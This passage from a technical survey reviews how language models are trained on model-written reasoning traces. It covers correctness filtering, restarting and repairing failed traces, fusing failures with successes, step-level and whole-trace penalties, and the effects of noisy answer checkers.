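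Correctness should matter most when a training example contains an answer and no reasoning, because a wrong answer then has no good steps around it and could teach only a wrong association. In *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?*, Niu, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained BAGEL, a model that handles both text and images, on examples of this kind. One task was to draw as many erasers as 3 − 2. BAGEL succeeded on 60% of one-step calculations when it wrote out its reasoning first and on 7% when it did not. The researchers collected images that BAGEL had drawn after reasoning, kept those that BAGEL itself classified as matching the request, and removed the reasoning. Training on the remaining request-image pairs raised success without written reasoning from 7% to 29%.

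A model can still learn a shortcut on a hard task when its training set keeps only matching images. In another test with filtered images, the model had to follow a chain of arbitrary rules to decide which of two objects to draw. When Niu and colleagues trained it directly on the longer chains, it ignored the rules and always drew the same object, which is right half the time. It learned the task when they started with short chains and moved on to longer ones.

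Trace length is a weaker explanation. Longer traces could reduce the damage from wrong solutions, since a single mistake takes up a smaller share of the text, but correctness did not matter less with longer traces in a comparison by Yu and colleagues. They used traces averaging about 1,300 tokens and traces averaging about 9,000, with the same loss function. With the longer traces, correct solutions led by 0.5 points for the smaller student and 2.1 for the larger one. With the shorter traces, they led by 0.6 points for the smaller student and trailed by 0.4 for the larger one.

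Length did have a large effect. Qwen3-14B-Base scored 29.3% after training on correct solutions that averaged 426 tokens, 47.5% with the 1,300-token traces and 56.1% with the 9,000-token ones. The short solutions came from a different collection of problems, so they differed in more than length. But these gaps in scores are many times larger than any the same study found between training on correct and incorrect traces.

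Much of the remaining disagreement comes from whether studies compare equal numbers of training examples or start from a fixed pool of generated solutions. With equal numbers, training on correct solutions usually gives better results, by about a point in the study by Yu and colleagues and by far more on Countdown. With a fixed pool, filtering can make the results worse. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 512 correct traces, and it scored 20.4%. When they added 2,560 incorrect traces to the training set, it scored 26.4%. The larger set resembles an unfiltered pool with a solve rate of 17%, so filtering such a pool would lower the score by 6 points.

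Some of that drop in performance may come from less training, because the researchers made 15 passes over each set, so the larger one provided six times as many updates. The benefit of adding incorrect traces also faded as the number of correct ones grew. In OpenThoughts, discarding a random half of the solutions lowered the score by less than a point, so a filter that removed no more than half would have had only a small loss to offset.

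A low solve rate therefore makes filtering take more compute, but it may also make the rejected solutions worse. The generator Yu and colleagues used was right in 46% of its attempts, and they acknowledge that many of its failures were nearly correct. They expect their conclusion to hold for local mistakes, but less so for reasoning that is wrong throughout. If a generator almost never solves a problem, more of its failures may resemble the lemonade solution than the product that started from the wrong term.

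## Learning from the solutions that the filter rejects

The incorrect solution to the product 8/4 × 12/8 × … used a sound method and went wrong only in its starting value. If the filter discards such a trace, the student can't learn from the sound part, but training the student to imitate the whole trace would also teach the error. Researchers have therefore tried restarting from the middle of a failed trace, joining it to a correct solution, and training the student to avoid it.

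### Restarting from a failed trace

When an attempt fails, ordinary sampling starts again from the beginning. *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems*, by researchers at Apple, describes an alternative called DART, which is unrelated to Tong and colleagues' DART-Math. Apple's method works in four steps.

1. The model writes one solution, always choosing the most probable token. If the answer matches the reference, the method keeps that solution and stops.
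2. Otherwise, the model divides the failed trace into steps. Step number *j* gets the score −(1/j) Σ log p(token), summed over the tokens in the step. The score is high where the model was unsure, especially early in the trace.
3. The method picks up to four high-scoring steps. For each, the model sees the problem, the earlier steps, the chosen step and the reference answer. It writes a short plan, then a replacement step that takes a different approach without revealing the answer. It does this twice per step.
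4. The method deletes the plan and everything that followed the replaced step. The model finishes the solution without seeing the answer, and the method keeps it if the result matches.

In one published example, sin(a + b) = 3/5 and cos(a + b) = 4/5, and the task is to find tan((a + b)/2). The model began with the half-angle formula, which was the right idea, but then expanded the sines and cosines until it had derived sin²a + cos²a = 1, which is true of every angle. The replacement step calculated tan(a + b) = 3/4, which the model never used. The model then went back to the half-angle formula, put in the values this time, and got (1 − 4/5)/(3/5) = 1/3. So the method can work just by interrupting an unproductive derivation, without finding the mistake, although the kept solution then contains a useless step.

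The researchers compared this with fresh sampling on 6,200 problems that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had failed on its first try, allowing each method up to eight new attempts per problem.

| | Fresh sampling | Restarting | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems with a kept solution | 2,168 | 2,971 | +37% |
| Solutions kept | 3,987 | 7,921 | +99% |
| Trillions of operations per attempted problem | 223 | 309 | +39% |
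| Trillions of operations per recovered problem | 637 | 645 | +1% |
| Trillions of operations per kept solution | 346 | 242 | −30% |

The 37% gain assumes an equal number of attempts, but restarting used an estimated 39% more compute. With that much compute, fresh sampling could make about 11 attempts per problem instead of eight, which would close some of the gap. The 39% estimate also leaves out the work of dividing traces into steps. On MATH-500, the largest fresh-sampling run solved 417 problems and the largest restarting run solved 394, though restarting solved some that fresh sampling had missed.

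On 125 MATH-500 problems where some restarts worked and others didn't, choosing uncertain steps led to the first success after just under four tries on average, compared with nearly seven when the steps were in random order. Showing the model the reference answer also helped, but wasn't essential. Restarting recovered 170 MATH-500 problems with the answer in the prompt and 158 without it, while simply resampling the chosen step recovered 148.

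Because the answer influences one step, unsound reasoning may have steered some of the kept traces toward it, and the researchers checked only final answers. The training results are still fairly reassuring. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set of traces and counted a test problem as solved if the model's most probable solution or any of 32 random ones was correct. Across two training collections and three tests, restarted traces gave scores 0.5 to 5.1 points higher than freshly sampled ones. Traces written with the answer in view from the start gave lower scores than freshly sampled ones in five of the six comparisons. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that such traces do harm, and suggests that showing the answer for a single step does less harm. But the researchers trained only once on each set, the sets differed in size, and they chose the best checkpoint using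 the test problems.

If a problem comes with a worked solution, the model can use it to look for the mistake in its failed attempt. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B-Instruct compare its failed trace with the reference solution, find the first wrong step and write a replacement. They threw out replacements that contained the final answer. They tested this on 334 olympiad-level problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts, with 32 new attempts from each starting point.

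| Where the new attempts started | Problems solved, out of 334 |
|---|---|
| From scratch | 40 |
| Just before the mistake, with no correction | 31 |
| After a correction written without the reference solution | 47 |
| After a correction written with the reference solution | 80 |

Going back to the right place did not help unless the model also received the correction. Even then, only 1,076 of 4,048 hard problems yielded a correction that led to at least one success. The method also requires one long comparison per failed trace and 32 continuations to test each correction.

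Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the sound opening of each trace and the correction, but not on the rest of the solution. In a trial on 235 problems, a model trained this way solved 202, while one trained on the complete corrected solutions solved 111. They suspect that copying a whole solution narrows what the model later tries. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on the openings and corrections averaged 34.9% on four competition benchmarks, compared with 32.0% for reinforcement learning alone. Fine-tuning on the reference solutions before reinforcement learning gave 21.2%, below the 25.1% that the model had scored before any training.

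A restart can also leave the mistake in place. Chen and Gao (2026), in *Reflective Recovery*, give the model the opening of a failed trace, errors included, and train it on the continuations that recover. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) applies a similar idea to problems the model solves almost every time, which give GRPO no signal. Starting from the opening of a rare failed attempt lowers the success rate, and the method chooses the length of that opening to bring the rate close to a target.

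### Joining failures to a success

Instead of repairing a failed trace, a developer can leave it as it is and put a correct solution after it. Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, call this trajectory fusion. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct makes 16 attempts at each problem, and the training example has the form

[wrong attempt, reflection, wrong attempt, reflection, …, correct attempt],

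where each reflection is a stock phrase that marks the previous attempt as mistaken. The number of wrong attempts to include is

k = min(k_max, α·r·u), rounded down,

where *r* is the share of attempts that failed, *u* is the number of different wrong answers, and α and k_max are settings. Suppose α = 1, k_max = 4 and 12 of the 16 attempts fail. If they give four different wrong answers, *k* is 0.75 × 4 = 3. If they all give the same one, *k* is 0 and the example contains only the correct solution, as in ordinary filtering. The method takes the shortest attempt for each wrong answer, starting with the most common answers.

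The student trains on the whole sequence with the usual loss, so it learns to write the wrong attempts, but always followed by a rejection and a correct solution. The table compares this with training on the same correct solutions alone. Each cell gives the score without fused failures, then with them.

| Student | Training examples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 15,000 | 72.3% → 79.2% | 29.5% → 36.6% | 6.4% → 8.6% |
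| Llama3-8B | 100,000 | 76.9% → 77.3% | 48.5% → 51.4% | 14.5% → 20.2% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 15,000 | 78.5% → 81.4% | 51.8% → 55.8% | 19.6% → 23.1% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 100,000 | 79.2% → 82.5% | 56.2% → 59.1% | 25.6% → 27.0% |

Deng and colleagues say that fusion helps most on harder benchmarks because short grade-school problems produce fewer instructive mistakes. The results fit this claim well for Llama3-8B with 100,000 examples, less well for DeepSeekMath-7B with 15,000, and not for the other two configurations. Averaged over all four, the gain is 3.4 points on GSM8K, 4.2 on MATH and 3.2 on OlympiadBench. The gain on OlympiadBench, the hardest of the three, is clearly the largest only when measured relative to the starting score.

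Fusion requires no extra sampling, since the developer already has the failed solutions, but its longer sequences take more compute to train on. The students therefore saw more text as well as more mistakes, and no experiment separates the two effects. One comparison suggests that the content of the mistakes matters. With the same average number of wrong attempts per example, Llama3-8B scored 43.2% on MATH when the attempts had different wrong answers and 40.7% when they shared the most common one.

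### Penalising the step that went wrong

Correct solutions can contain bad steps too, and training on more of these solutions may reinforce those steps. In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) kept the problems fixed and increased the number of correct model-written solutions from 10,000 to 128,000. Accuracy eventually stopped improving, and on GSM8K it fell. They blamed wrong or irrelevant steps that checking the final answer doesn't catch. To test this, they trained a student on solutions that reached the right answer despite inserted steps that usually lead to failure. The student did worse than the model that had generated the solutions.

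Their remedy is to judge each step by how it changes the chance of success. Let Q(y₁…yᵢ) be the probability of reaching the reference answer when a model continues from step *i*. The *advantage* of that step is

A(yᵢ) = Q(y₁…yᵢ) − Q(y₁…yᵢ₋₁).

In one of their examples, 4 apples and 3 pears cost $25, 7 apples and 6 pears cost $49, and the task is to find the price of an apple. A model writes 4x + 3y = 25 and 7x + 6y = 49. Suppose 60% of its continuations from this point are correct. The success rates in the table are invented.

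| Next step | Success rate afterwards | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Double the first equation and subtract the second, giving x = 1 | 95% | +0.35 |
| Add the equations, giving 11x + 9y = 74 | 25% | −0.35 |
| State that y = 5 | 0% | −0.60 |

Adding the equations is valid, but it tends to lead the model away from the solution. If a trace adds them and still recovers, an answer filter keeps it and the student learns the unhelpful step. If the trace fails, penalising all of it would also discourage the two correct equations at the start. Using the advantage instead penalises the step that lowered the chance of success.

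In their main experiments, Setlur and colleagues used a shortcut. They took eight failed traces per problem and sampled continuations to find the first step from which the model could no longer recover. They paired the trace up to that step with a correct solution and trained on the pairs with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), whose loss is

−log σ(β log [π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − β log [π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)]).

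Here y⁺ is the correct solution, y⁻ the failed one, π the student, π₀ the student before this training, and β a setting. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the student favours y⁺ over y⁻ more strongly than it did at the start.

On GSM8K and MATH, this per-step training performed as well as ordinary fine-tuning on about eight times as much synthetic data. Training on the model's own correct solutions performed only as well as fine-tuning on twice as much. Ordinary DPO, which paired complete correct traces with complete failed ones, did no better than fine-tuning.

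Learning from rejected solutions saves data but not compute. With eight steps per trace and five continuations per step, searching eight failed traces could take 320 continuations for a single problem. Yang and colleagues avoid this search by having the model compare its trace with a worked solution, but this only works when one is available.

The estimates also depend on the model that writes the continuations. On a toy path-finding task, per-step training worked well when it started from a lightly trained model, but not when it started from one that had been trained for too long. The overtrained model had memorised a shortcut and used it in its continuations, which made bad steps look good.

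### Penalising whole traces

Penalising complete failures requires no search, but it can destabilise training. *Harnessing Negative Signals* (2025) deals with this in a two-stage method called Reinforcement Distillation. The student first trains on about 78,000 correct traces from a stronger model in the usual way. It then trains on about 53,000 pairs of a correct trace y⁺ and a failed trace y⁻ for the same problem *x*, with the loss

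−(1/|y⁺|) log p(y⁺ | x) + α(1/|y⁻|) log p(y⁻ | x),

where |y| is the number of tokens in a trace. Minimising the first term makes the correct trace more likely, and minimising the second makes the failed trace less likely. The researchers set α to 0.8, so a failure counts for a little less than a success.

That small difference matters because the first term can't fall below zero, but the second has no lower limit, so the student can keep reducing its loss by making failures ever less likely. Training collapsed when failures had full weight. A lower weight also preserves some of the training on steps the two traces share. If the traces are equally long and open with the same steps, α = 1 cancels the training on those steps exactly, while α = 0.8 leaves a fifth of it.

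This method gave better results in mathematics than fine-tuning on correct traces alone, or than following this fine-tuning with DPO or a related method, SimPO. The extra work is mostly a second round of training, since the failed traces are left over from filtering.

*NFT* (2025) uses failures without an unlimited penalty. If a model solves a problem with probability *r*, its distribution over solutions is a mixture of correct and incorrect ones:

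r·π⁺(y) + (1 − r)·π⁻(y) = π_old(y).

The method trains π⁺, the distribution the developer wants, by writing π⁻ in terms of it and making the observed failures likely under π⁻. Suppose r = 0.25 and the old model gives a particular wrong solution a probability of 0.12. The solution's probability under π⁻ is then at most 0.12/0.75 = 0.16, which it reaches when its probability under π⁺ is zero. After that, training gains nothing by pushing the solution down further.

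When a model trains on its own samples, it may not need to imitate successes. At the first step, imitating its successes and imitating its failures would change it in exactly opposite directions, so penalising the failures has the same effect as rewarding the successes. After that, the effects differ. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025), training only on penalties raised the share of problems solved at least once, for every number of attempts up to 256. Training only on rewards improved single attempts but lowered that share when there were many attempts. A reward concentrates probability on solutions the model has already found, while a penalty spreads it over other solutions that already have some probability under the model. Penalties might therefore help preserve the rare methods that filtering tends to crowd out.

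This equivalence also means that if the model never solves a problem, penalising its failures changes nothing on average, because there are no successes to reward. Each penalty moves the model away from the solution it has just tried, but these changes average out to zero.

The kind of failure matters as well. Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, argue that models soon learn to avoid obvious errors and gain more from convincing ones. They used reinforcement learning to train a separate model to write well-organised solutions with wrong answers. In one example, their scoring model gave such a solution 3.34, the correct solution 3.21 and an ordinary failure −3.13. When the convincing failures were used as the rejected half of DPO pairs, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been through reinforcement learning, improved by an average of 2.03%. Ordinary failures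 failed to improve at least one of the three models tested. The gain has to be weighed against the compute needed to train both a generator of wrong solutions and a model to score them.

### Wrong labels and problems without a success

Nearly all of these methods use a reference answer to decide which traces failed, so an error in that answer can make them treat a correct solution as a failure. This can do more harm than in filtering, where the student only loses an example. If a method penalises the correct solution, the student learns to avoid it. In a fused trace, the student would read the correct solution, then a phrase calling it mistaken, then perhaps a wrong answer presented as the right one. Among the failures that Tian and colleagues collected, 71% may have been marking errors, in which case penalising the failures would mostly have discouraged correct work.

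Gupta and Joshi give a formula for the damage in reinforcement learning. If a checker accepts a share *a* of wrong answers and rejects a share *r* of correct ones, and the errors are otherwise random, the training signal shrinks by the factor

1 − a − r.

With the error rates they report for MATH-500, this is 0.50 for the language-model judge and 0.90 for the rule-based checker.

A weaker signal doesn't always produce a much worse model. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports experiments with deliberately corrupted rewards for programming. The model's best average score on the tests was 0.892 with both error rates at 5%, and 0.869 with both at 30%, where the formula gives a signal of only 0.4. It fell to 0.781 with both at 50%, where the reward carries no information about correctness. Most settings were run only once, and the errors were random. A wrong reference answer is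 more harmful because it makes the filter reject every correct solution to that problem, so the errors don't average out.

Trajectory fusion and Reinforcement Distillation also need at least one correct solution to each problem. At a solve rate of 1%, 16 attempts per problem leave about 85% of problems without a correct solution, so these methods help little on the hardest problems. Restarting doesn't need an earlier correct solution, but one of the new attempts has to reach the reference answer.

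When even a stronger model fails to solve a problem, *ReflectRL* (2026) has the student examine the flawed trace and solve the problem from there, which can be easier than starting from nothing. Training then shifts the student toward solving problems directly, since it won't have a trace to criticise at test time. The method improved results for all four models tested, across nine benchmarks.
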